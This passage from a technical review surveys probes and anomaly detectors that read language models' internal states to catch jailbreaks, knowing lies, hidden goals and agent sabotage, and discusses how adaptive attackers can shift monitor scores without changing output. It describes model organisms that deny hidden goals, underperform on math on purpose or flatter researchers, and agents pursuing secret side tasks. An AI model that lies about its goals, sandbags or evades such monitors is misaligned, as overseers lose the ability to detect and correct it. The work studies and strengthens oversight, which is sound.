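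The probes may partly detect an upcoming refusal, which a jailbreak template prevents. Doda did not record whether the models complied, so the study can't test this.

Doda also applied the probes to earlier tokens. A search could locate the original request inside the prompt in 87 of the 250 wrapped requests that the Llama probe missed, and the probe scored above its threshold somewhere in each of those 87. Doda concludes that evidence of harm appears earlier and fades by the last token, but these scores are weak evidence for that, because the highest score anywhere in an XSTest question averaged 0.998, as high as in the hidden requests. A monitor that used the maximum score over all tokens would have flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest question.

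A model of the whole sequence worked better. Doda reduced each token's state to 64 dimensions and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. In each model, a prompt switches between two conditions, and each condition has its own Gaussian distribution of token states. The detector compares how well the two models fit a new prompt. It caught 97 to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6 to 15% of the XSTest questions.

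But XSTest questions don't come in jailbreak templates, so a detector that recognized only the templates could get the same result. Such a detector would also flag a request for a cake recipe written in a role-play template. Doda did not test harmless requests in jailbreak templates.

### Linear boundaries and class means on a new benchmark

The type of probe also affects how well it transfers. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) compared trained linear probes with simpler scores based on the average safe and average unsafe states. They tested nine instruction-tuned models of up to 70 billion parameters on seven safety benchmarks, reading the last prompt token at every layer.

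On familiar benchmarks, a linear probe on the final layer had an average AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. Geometry-Lite, which combines several scores from every layer, reached 0.955. At a false positive rate of 3%, the best single layer caught 56.4% of unsafe prompts and Geometry-Lite caught 64.3%. A score that projects each layer's state onto the line between the two class means had an AUROC of 0.911.

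The researchers then trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. The best single-layer probe fell to 0.842, while the class-mean score fell only to 0.889, level with linear probes combined across all layers. The advantage varied by benchmark. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts, the class-mean score reached 0.877 and the best single-layer probe reached 0.751, but on DoNotAnswer the single-layer probe was slightly ahead.

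Sim and Park measured the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, divided by the spread within each class. On the training benchmarks, this separation was 2.70 for linear probes and just over 1 for class means. On the benchmark left out of training, linear probes kept 43% of their separation on average, but only 31% when that benchmark was one of the three hardest. Class means kept about 120% on average and 92 to 95% on the three hardest. This put class means only slightly ahead on the hardest benchmarks, with a separation of about 0.95 against 0.85 for linear probes.

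A small example shows how a trained boundary can lose so much separation on a new benchmark. Suppose harmful and harmless training prompts differ by 1 in a coordinate that reflects harm and has a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.5 in an independent coordinate that reflects a formatting quirk and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best linear boundary for these prompts gives the quirk 50 times as much weight as harm and separates the classes by 5.1 standard deviations. Projecting onto the line between the class means gives the quirk half as much weight as harm and separates the classes by only 1.25. On a new benchmark without the quirk, the separation falls to 0.2 for the trained boundary and 1.0 for the line between the means.

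A Mahalanobis detector scales by the covariance matrix, which favors low-variance directions in the same way. Sim and Park's class-mean scores omit this scaling. On the three hardest benchmarks, a detector using only straight-line distances to the class means had an AUROC of 0.837 and caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false positive rate. The version using only linear boundaries had an AUROC of 0.825 and caught 33.8%. These results give operators who expect unfamiliar prompts a reason to test the simpler distance score too, but neither score is good enough to block users.

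### Following the states as the model writes

A monitor that waits for the answer can look for signs that the model is complying. *TrajGuard* starts from the observation that jailbreak prompts often have states close to those of harmless prompts, but that the states move toward a harmful region as the model answers. It works in four steps:

1. After each new token, it averages the states of the last three tokens in each of eight selected layers and reduces each average to 64 dimensions.
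2. It compares the Mahalanobis distances to two references, fitted to 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions.
3. It smooths the difference over eight tokens, averages it across layers and blends it with earlier scores.
4. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, it pauses the answer and asks the model itself whether the text so far is unsafe. It stops the answer if the model says yes and resets the score if it says no.

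The researchers tested 12 attacks and had GPT-4o judge whether the responses were harmful, so the results measure compliance. Compared with no defense, *TrajGuard* reduced the attacks' success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B. For most attacks, it intervened after about 18 to 33 tokens, when a harmful answer may already have begun.

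On Vicuna-7B, the complete system did not raise the false positive rate on ordinary instructions and raised it by 1.5 percentage points on XSTest. Without the model's own check, the rate on the two sets together rose by 18.4 points. The researchers had set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of harmless scores to keep the false positive rate at or below 0.5%, so it missed that target on the test prompts.

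They also removed the distance monitor and had the model check its answer every 40 tokens. The false positive rate was the same as for the full system, but the checks added 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. Using the distances to decide when to check therefore saves time. It's unclear how much the distances help catch jailbreaks, because the paper does not give attack success rates for the two partial versions.

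### Controls for a convincing test

A good test needs harmless prompts that match the harmful ones in topic, length and format. The most informative design tests harmful and harmless requests, each both plain and inside the same jailbreak template. If the template raises the score equally for both kinds of request, the detector is responding to the template. If plain harmful requests score high but wrapped ones don't, the template is hiding the harm from the detector. The distance detector's gain on MOOD's jailbreaks needs this control too, because MOOD's 1% false positive rate is based on ordinary safe conversations.

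Tehabsim and colleagues ran part of such a test on MTK with 850 harmful requests, using an attack that adds a fixed template and a string of tokens chosen to defeat refusals. With Llama-3-8B, MTK caught 96.9% of the prompts without the string and 0.7% with it. With Mistral-7B, it caught more than 99% either way. Rewording requests is another useful control. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which argues that probes for malicious input fail to generalize, used a language model to reword instructions without changing their meaning.

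The test should also include whole datasets not used for training or for setting the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 Dolly instructions and applied them to real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat. MTK flagged 11.6 to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, and a linear probe flagged 12.4 to 19.8%. Similarly, the middle-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 1.8% of general instructions at its threshold but 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

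Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts fixes the false alarms but lowers recall. With a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the best internal-state detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested caught an average of 41.6% of attacks across 12 types. On Llama-3-8B, MTK had the highest average AUROC in the study, at 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

Finally, a test of jailbreak detection needs to record whether the model complied. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes on the last prompt token to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. Accuracy exceeded 80%, compared with 50% for chance. Among probes trained on a single layer, accuracy was slightly higher at deeper layers. The same types of attack appeared in training and testing, so the probes may have partly learned which types usually work.

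It is harder to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones than from ordinary chat. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports on a signal, computed from a model's output logits, that is positive when compliance outweighs refusal. The signal was positive for 92.3% of successful jailbreaks but also for 49.7% of failed ones.

Labels for compliance can also be wrong. In the same study, automated judges disagreed about some combinations of model and attack. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 responses that HarmBench's criteria had counted as harmful, and only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. A probe trained on such labels would learn mostly from attacks that produced nothing usable.

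## Whether a lie can be read from the final layer

A lie is harder to label than a jailbreak because the label depends on what the model believes as well as what it writes. Several groups have found internal signals of dishonesty, but mostly by probing layers before the last one, and it is often unclear whether the models they studied were lying.

### What counts as a knowing falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is not lying, because it believes the date. Misleading truths don't count either. If an assistant runs one test out of fifty and reports that every test it ran passed, the report is true, so a perfect falsehood detector would not flag it. If a model believes that a meeting is on Tuesday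 but says Wednesday, that is a knowing falsehood even if the meeting has moved to Wednesday.

A false answer doesn't by itself show that a model intends to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player, for example, bluffs to mislead an opponent. But a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the dog.

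Knowing falsehoods are easier to study than strategic deception because researchers don't have to establish a motive. They still have to establish a belief, and Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

1. The context clearly supports the statement, for example because a tool has just returned it.
2. The model makes the statement under neutral conditions and contradicts it only when researchers add some pressure or incentive.
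3. The model could not have done well in training without learning the statement.

The first kind of evidence makes a falsehood contextual, which means that the transcript alone exposes it. The false claims about function calls in MOOD are of this kind, since the error message is there for anyone to read. Other falsehoods are introspective: to recognize them, a monitor needs information about the model that the transcript does not contain. (Contradicting a well-known fact is a borderline case, because a text monitor probably knows the fact too.)

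### The same denial from two models

To study introspective falsehoods, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular flaw. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to steer questions about graphics processors toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny having this goal. When a user asks this model whether it has a hidden goal of promoting Bird Labs, its denial is a lie, but a model organism with a different hidden goal can give the same denial truthfully.

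The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. A probe then separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on familiar data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

The two models in this comparison have different weights, so their states would differ somewhat on the same text even if neither were lying. A second test avoids this problem by using only the Bird Labs model, which has its goal only when the last line of the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. The model recommended Bird Labs to those users in answer to 158 of 159 new questions about graphics processors, and never recommended it to users on the free tier.

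The researchers tested whether the probe could separate the model's denials of the Bird Labs goal from its honest denials of other goals. The AUROC was 0.997 on the enterprise tier and 0.745 on the free tier. If the probe responded only to lying, the free-tier figure should have been about 0.5, so some of the signal may come from the topic of the question or from a remnant of the trained goal. Free-tier scores were still low. At a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest enterprise answers, the probe caught 94% of enterprise lies and flagged only 2% of free-tier denials.

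### The state that produces "No"

Suppose that the honest and the lying model both begin their answer with "No". In both models, the final hidden state just before that word has to give "No" a high probability. If the models share an unembedding matrix, assign the same probability to every possible next token, and meet the conditions under which those probabilities determine the normalized final state, then their normalized final states are identical, and no monitor that reads only those states can tell the models apart.

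But two models can write the same word almost every time while giving it different probabilities. Suppose the honest model gives "No" a probability of 0.99999 and "Yes" 0.00001, while the lying model gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The difference in log-probability between "No" and "Yes" is then 11.5 for the honest model and 6.9 for the lying one. A linear probe on the normalized final state can recover these values, just as it can recover a guard model's verdict. The gap between the models could also go the other way, because training a model to deny something firmly could make its false "No" more confident than an honest one.

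Earlier layers do not have to produce the next word directly, so they can represent the true answer and the instruction to lie separately. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) offers some evidence for this from experiments that switched off parts of a model while it was lying on instruction. The lie depended on template tokens between the question and the reply. At those tokens, attention gathered information from the subject of the question around layer 10 and from words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The last token, which produces the first word of the lie, then took in the result around layer 13.

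An earlier study also traced instructed lying to a small part of the network. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, prompted LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie about true-or-false questions and found five layers that seemed especially important. They could make the model answer honestly by intervening on 46 attention heads in those layers.

These experiments identify the computations that a lie depends on, but they do not measure how much information about the lie remains at the final layer. The prompts in both studies also instructed the model to lie. A model with a hidden goal has no such instruction in its prompt, so the computation may take place elsewhere in the model.

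### Apollo's probes and an earlier failure

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, published a set of linear probes for deception. To create training data, the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be either honest or deceptive, then inserted a fact as its reply with the last five words removed. Bajwa and Poesio explain that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and that its words were the same in both cases. The probe could therefore only separate the two cases by a difference that came from the instruction.

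Apollo reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the averages for ordinary responses. The code instead used the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across responses. Correcting this reduced recall on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%, possibly because some short responses had high averages, and pooling by token had given those responses little weight. Such a correction would usually lower the threshold and increase recall, since averages usually vary less than single token scores.

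Cooney and colleagues then tested this kind of probe on models with hidden goals. They trained 13 model organisms with seven kinds of hidden behavior. One treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine word forms when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

They compared Apollo's method with their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads a single layer at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied. A third detector uses only output probabilities from the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so chance is 0.5.

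| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden goals | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, hidden goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On lies about hidden goals, Apollo's method had near-chance accuracy but still scored a lie above an honest answer 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75). Part of the failure was due to the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that 1% of ordinary responses exceeded it. Very few lies about hidden goals scored that high. For example, a detector that catches 5% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. A better threshold would help, but an AUROC of 0.75 is too low for a reliable monitor at any threshold.

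The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender secret in an ordinary model's system prompt instead of training it into the model, Apollo's method was still at chance, so it apparently did not carry over to this style of lie. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in the same test, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened the signal it uses.

### The FIBS dataset and its probes

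Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that earlier probes were too simple and trained on too little data. Their dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. All the falsehoods are contextual or contradict well-known facts, so the labels do not depend on which model reads the transcripts. About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an added question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a true or false reply. Others come from deception games or from assistants that misreport what their tools did.

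The researchers trained four types of probe on the hidden states of nine models:

- **LinearEnsemble** averages the scores of linear probes on separate layers, all reading the last token.
- **MLPEnsemble** does the same with small neural networks.
- **EFC** combines layers at each token and summarizes how the result varies from token to token.
- **Axial** is a small transformer whose attention runs across tokens and across layers.

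All four probes learn from labeled falsehoods, so none of them is an anomaly detector. EFC's covariance matrix describes variation among the tokens of one transcript, whereas the matrix in a Mahalanobis detector describes a reference set of normal behavior.

Every probe in the study reads the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth, so none reads the last layer. The results therefore support reading internal states, but they do not test final-layer geometry.

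### Follow-up questions and the contrast score

A falsehood probe needs a statement to judge, but an agent that secretly copies passwords may not be stating anything. Hollinsworth and colleagues solve this by adding a question after each of the agent's actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then insert the answer themselves, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and run the probe on both versions. The contrast score is

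$$c = s(\text{lie answer}) - s(\text{truthful answer}),$$

where $s$ is the probe's score. For this question, the "lie answer" is always "No.", because that is what an agent with something to hide would say.

Suppose an agent has just copied some passwords, and the probe scores "No." at 0.9 and "Yes." at 0.2, for a contrast of 0.7. For an agent that has only done its job, "No." is true and "Yes." is false, so the scores might be 0.1 and 0.8, for a contrast of −0.7. If an unusual topic raises both scores by the same amount, the contrast stays the same. The method takes some extra computation to process the question and both answers. The monitor also reads states from an interrogation after the action, not the states that produced the action.

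### Results on sabotage

In the benchmarks SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an agent works on an ordinary task and, in some runs, is also told to do a hidden side task. On SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues ran each agent 700 times across 14 scenarios, half of them with a side task. A monitor should give high scores to every step from the agent's first move on the side task onward, and low scores to all earlier steps and all honest runs.

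The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probes' advantage was larger at low false positive rates. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the EFC probe caught 73% of the sabotage steps on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 30% for the agent's own model monitoring the transcript. But with Kimi K3 as the agent, a text monitor built on GPT-6.1 Sol caught more sabotage than any probe at the same false positive rate. The researchers set these thresholds on the test steps themselves, so the rates could differ in a new setting.

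The text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt, which describes the side task, but attention can carry that description into the states that the probes read. The probes can't have relied on the prompt alone, because steps before the sabotage have the same prompt and count as negatives. Still, the agent's falsehoods about the side task are contextual, because the prompt describes that task. These results show that a probe can be a strong monitor that uses little compute, but they do not show that it can detect a belief acquired in training.

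### Results on hidden goals

The model organisms provide a better test of that. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of Cooney and colleagues' hidden behaviors plus Bird Labs. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, removed its written reasoning, and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They then compared the axial probe with a simpler measure, the self-report logit, which is the log-probability that the model answers "No" to the added question minus the log-probability that it answers "Yes".

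| Hidden behavior | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Recall, axial probe | Recall, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
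| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms on math in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

At a false positive rate of at most 2%, median recall was 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report, so either method would miss most lies about a typical hidden goal.

The self-report column is the study's most direct evidence about the final layer, although Hollinsworth and colleagues include it only as a baseline. If "Yes" and "No" are single tokens, the self-report logit is a linear probe on the normalized final state, with weights that come from the unembedding matrix rather than from training on examples of lies. It performed about as well as a probe with 7.6 million parameters that reads six layers, and had the higher AUROC on four of the eight behaviors.

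The final layer can carry a usable signal about a lie, at least when the model is about to say whether it was truthful. The signal might be weaker at the original denial, and a trained probe on the final layer might do better than this fixed one, but the study tests neither possibility.

The two methods also performed similarly when the researchers used hints to push models away from their own answers. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, supplied an answer key that was sometimes wrong, and then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and the self-report logit both separated honest from dishonest cases almost perfectly. The probe did better in the smallest Qwen3.5 model and in two of the three Nemotron-3 models.

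Self-report did less well on political questions that Chinese models tend to answer with false official positions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen3.5 models, while every probe reached at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But each model's truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 of the 90 questions, so the probes' scores may partly reflect which question the model was answering rather than whether the answer was truthful.

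### Why FIBS succeeded where earlier probes failed

Did-You-Lie had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the hidden-goal models. To compare the methods, Hollinsworth and colleagues scored similar lies against honest answers to control questions, and their axial probe reached 0.94. Part of the improvement came from the probe's design. Linear probes trained on the same data but limited to one layer had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on which of the deepest four of the six layers they used. The remaining difference could come from the training data, the questions or the way the probe reads the answer, but the researchers did not test these separately.

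In this comparison, the models' written reasoning stayed in the context, and it often stated the hidden goal. For example, the gender model writes that it knows the user is female and should deny it. The axial probe could detect traces of those sentences, so 0.94 is too high an estimate of how well it would detect a goal that the model never writes down. The results in the table above give a better estimate because the reasoning was removed.

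Searching for a single internal feature labeled "deception" has worked less well. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which a player with a secret role gains by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into thousands of features, each labeled automatically. Features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" rarely activated during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down did not stop the lying, though the same technique could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

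This casts doubt on the labels but not on the presence of a signal. In a second test, about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues found that feature activations as a whole separated responses that made the illegal trade from refusals. But the features that separated them best concerned trade execution code and quantity fields in structured data, so they may reflect whether the model placed a trade rather than whether it lied. The researchers describe all these findings as preliminary.

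### Deciding whether a model lied

All these tests depend on labels, and a label can be wrong even when the transcript looks like an obvious lie, for example because the model is role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a dataset that also supplied some of the FIBS transcripts, the model plays a secret service agent with reason to hide a security breach from the president. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a false assurance, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction.

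A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon that identity. But with the MASK prompts, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. A researcher who labeled "I am Qwen" as a lie might be training a detector on a sincere statement.

Fine-tuning a model to say something false does not guarantee that it is lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of other researchers' model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many of those organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked that model about four hidden behaviors it had never been trained to have, it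 confessed to them in 17.5% to 20% of the questions. For two newer Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%.

To confirm that their own model organisms held the hidden belief, Cooney and colleagues kept only answers in which the written reasoning showed it. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as the French translation. The newer of their two base models acted on its trained belief about gender in 78% of such cases. But as they acknowledge, proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that another method has already caught.

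Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same kind of filter, so neither study shows how probes perform on lies that a model never reasons about in writing. Operators most need probes for these lies. Such lies may become more common because, as Hollinsworth and colleagues point out, models are becoming more capable without written reasoning.

A probe's misses are hard to interpret. For example, the axial probe caught only 5% of the lies told by the model that underperforms on math. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when the conversation contained no math. When they added an earlier turn in which the model got a math question wrong, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the wrong answer also put evidence against the denial into the transcript, which made the falsehood partly contextual. Researchers who explain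 a miss by saying that the model did not believe it was lying need evidence of belief that does not come from the detector, because otherwise no result could count against the probe.

Even with perfect labels, different lies might share no internal state. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can recognize the pattern, but the program may have no internal feature for it, because each move comes from a separate search. If some lies arise similarly, a probe trained on other lies could miss them at every layer, including the last.

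## How detection holds up when someone tries to avoid it

Most of the lies and attacks in these tests came from people and models that didn't take the monitor into account. An operator also has to plan for users who know a monitor exists and try to evade it.

### Changed conditions, ordinary attacks and adaptive attacks

Under ordinary distribution shift, a monitor receives unfamiliar data but nobody is trying to avoid detection, as when harmless users start writing in Swahili. In an ordinary attack, someone tries to make the model comply with a harmful request but ignores the monitor. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also tries to avoid detection by the monitor. They may know only whether the service blocked an earlier request, or they may know every weight in the monitor.

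Good results on ordinary attacks do not carry over to adaptive attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a harmful request, and a monitor catches 950 of them. It catches 95% of attackers who choose a wording at random, but none of those who know which 50 wordings it misses and use one of them. A larger test set of ordinary attacks would measure the 95% more precisely, but it would not show how the monitor performs against informed attackers. Real attackers usually fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how much they can learn about the monitor.

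### Different generations with the same score

A monitor reduces a state with thousands of coordinates to a single score, so many different states must share each score. The earlier example of a linear probe, with weights (2, −1) and a constant of −0.5, gives the states (1, 0.5) and (2, 2.5) the same score of 1. In general, for any vector $v$ perpendicular to the weights $u$,

$$u^\top (h + v) + b = u^\top h + b .$$

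With 4,096 coordinates, the states that share a score form a 4,095-dimensional surface. For a Mahalanobis detector, this surface is an ellipsoid. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, the points (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) both have a distance of 1. More flexible probes also give different states the same score, because no continuous function can assign a unique number to every point in a space of two or more dimensions.

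A good monitor should give low scores to many different harmless states, so shared scores are not in themselves a flaw. A monitor fails only if a harmful generation also gets a low score. This requires that the model can produce harmful text from low-scoring states and that some input leads it to those states. The geometry doesn't guarantee either condition, because a model's inputs can produce only some of the mathematically possible vectors.

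Researchers therefore have to test whether such inputs exist and can be found. Bailey and colleagues reported in December 2024 that adaptive attacks defeated both probes and Mahalanobis detectors. *Activation Monitoring* found that monitors reading internal states were more robust to adversarial pressure than text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker had. These findings are compatible because a monitor can be harder to defeat than a text classifier and still be defeated.

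A model can noticeably shift the score of a linear probe on its final state while writing the same harmful text. The normalized final state and the next-token probabilities usually determine each other, so a model can't write a harmful word with high probability unless its final state gives that word a high probability. But this leaves the probabilities of the other words largely open. If an unlikely token's probability rises from one in 100 million to one in 100,000, the text will almost never change, yet the token's log-probability rises by 6.9. The probe's score is a weighted sum of such log-probabilities, so these changes can move it.

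Harmful text can also come entirely from ordinary next-word predictions. In a phishing email, "account" is a likely word after "please confirm your", just as it is in a real message from a bank. The harm comes from who sends the email and why, and predicting the next word doesn't require that information. Even a monitor that kept all the information in the final state could fail, because the harmful and harmless states might be nearly identical.

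### What more tokens and layers add

Reading more tokens can turn many weak signals into a strong one. Suppose the average token in harmful text scores $\delta$ standard deviations higher than the average token in harmless text, and any two token scores in the same text have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging over $n$ tokens separates the two kinds of text by

$$\delta \sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

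standard deviations. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 300 tokens, the separation is 1.7 if the scores are independent, but only 0.43 if their correlation is 0.05. Neighboring tokens share a topic and a style, so some correlation is likely. If an adaptive attack reduces $\delta$ to zero, the separation is zero however many tokens the monitor averages.

Monitoring additional layers can recover information that the last one has lost, and it makes evasion harder if the attacker has to keep several scores low at once. Adding coordinates does not by itself make evasion harder. The 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B produce 131,072 numbers per token, but a linear probe that combines them all still produces one score, so the activations can vary in 131,071 independent directions without changing it. Each extra coordinate gives the monitor more to measure but also adds another such direction.

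Any real protection would come from the dependence between layers. Each layer's state depends on the states before it, and the final state has to produce the harmful text. An input that makes one layer look ordinary may make another look unusual, or it may stop the model from giving a useful answer. How much this constrains an attacker depends on the model and the monitor, so only adaptive tests can measure it.

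### The Gemini probes under changed conditions

Probes can fail under unfamiliar conditions even when no attacker is adapting to them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash and monitor only the input, not the model's output.

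The task is difficult because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary questions from people who defend computer systems. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on new examples of both, very long prompts and two sets of jailbreaks. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each monitor missed. The simple probe averages a linear score over all tokens. The selected probe is a new design that takes weighted averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest one. The last column gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a text classifier.

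| Harmful test prompts | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every harmful request in a very long prompt, because averaging over so many tokens hides a brief signal. Once the researchers identified this problem, they could fix it by changing the probe's design or by training on long prompts. The selected probe's design fixed it without long training prompts. Another probe, which used attention to weight the tokens, missed 87.9% of these requests when trained without long prompts and 1.3% when trained with them, but the long prompts made training 22 times as expensive.

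The selected probe caught 97.6% of the existing jailbreaks but only 57.5% of the requests from automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so its high score on one collection did not carry over to the other. Kramár and colleagues call the second collection "adaptive", but its final version includes only one attempt per request, so it does not show what an attacker could achieve by responding to the monitor over many attempts.

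One alternative probe missed only 3.9% of the red-teaming requests, but it falsely flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, far too many for everyday use. The selected probe falsely flagged 1.2%.

The researchers also combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified a prompt only when the probe's score was inconclusive. Using Gemini on about 8% of prompts gave a lower estimated error than using either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work, but Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

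### A replay against the Iris Cyber Probe

Replaying recorded attacks can show how many ordinary attacks a new monitor would have caught. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, ran such a test on the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its Beam model. Iris reads the state entering block 26 (counting from zero), which is not the last block. It reduces each token's state from 5,120 coordinates to 64 features, then updates a running summary of the conversation, so its score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current token.

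The researchers divided conversations between users and AI agents into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk as harmful or harmless. They trained Iris on about a million of these chunks and set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, Iris caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. A text monitor built on Kimi K3 caught 72.7% of harmful chunks.

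Iris flagged 10.83% of harmless chunks, but most of these false alarms came from conversations that also contained harmful chunks. In entirely harmless conversations, it flagged only 0.80% of chunks. The researchers read some of the false alarms from harmful conversations, and many seemed to be harmful, so the labels may have missed some harm. At a stricter setting, which flagged 0.98% of harmless conversations, recall on harmful chunks fell to 65.0%.

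Iris also performed worse under ordinary distribution shift. Alfano and colleagues trained one version only on conversations from their automated red teaming, and another on a similar number of chunks that also included deployment data and conversations bought from vendors. On deployment and vendor conversations, the first version had an AUROC of 0.698 and the second 0.836, counting only false positive rates up to 10% and rescaling so that chance is still 0.5.

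The replay used attacks that Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from Gray Swan, had made on Beam. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. Iris flagged 1,171 of the successful attempts before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. That left 87 unflagged, so the success rate would have been 0.56% if the service had blocked every flagged attempt in time. With only the flags raised before the answer began, it would have been 0.72%.

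The attempts covered 88 kinds of harmful behavior. Before monitoring, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of them, and Iris missed at least one success on 16 of those 77 (21%). Iris missed about 7% of all successful attempts, but the 21% figure is more worrying if an attacker needs only one success.

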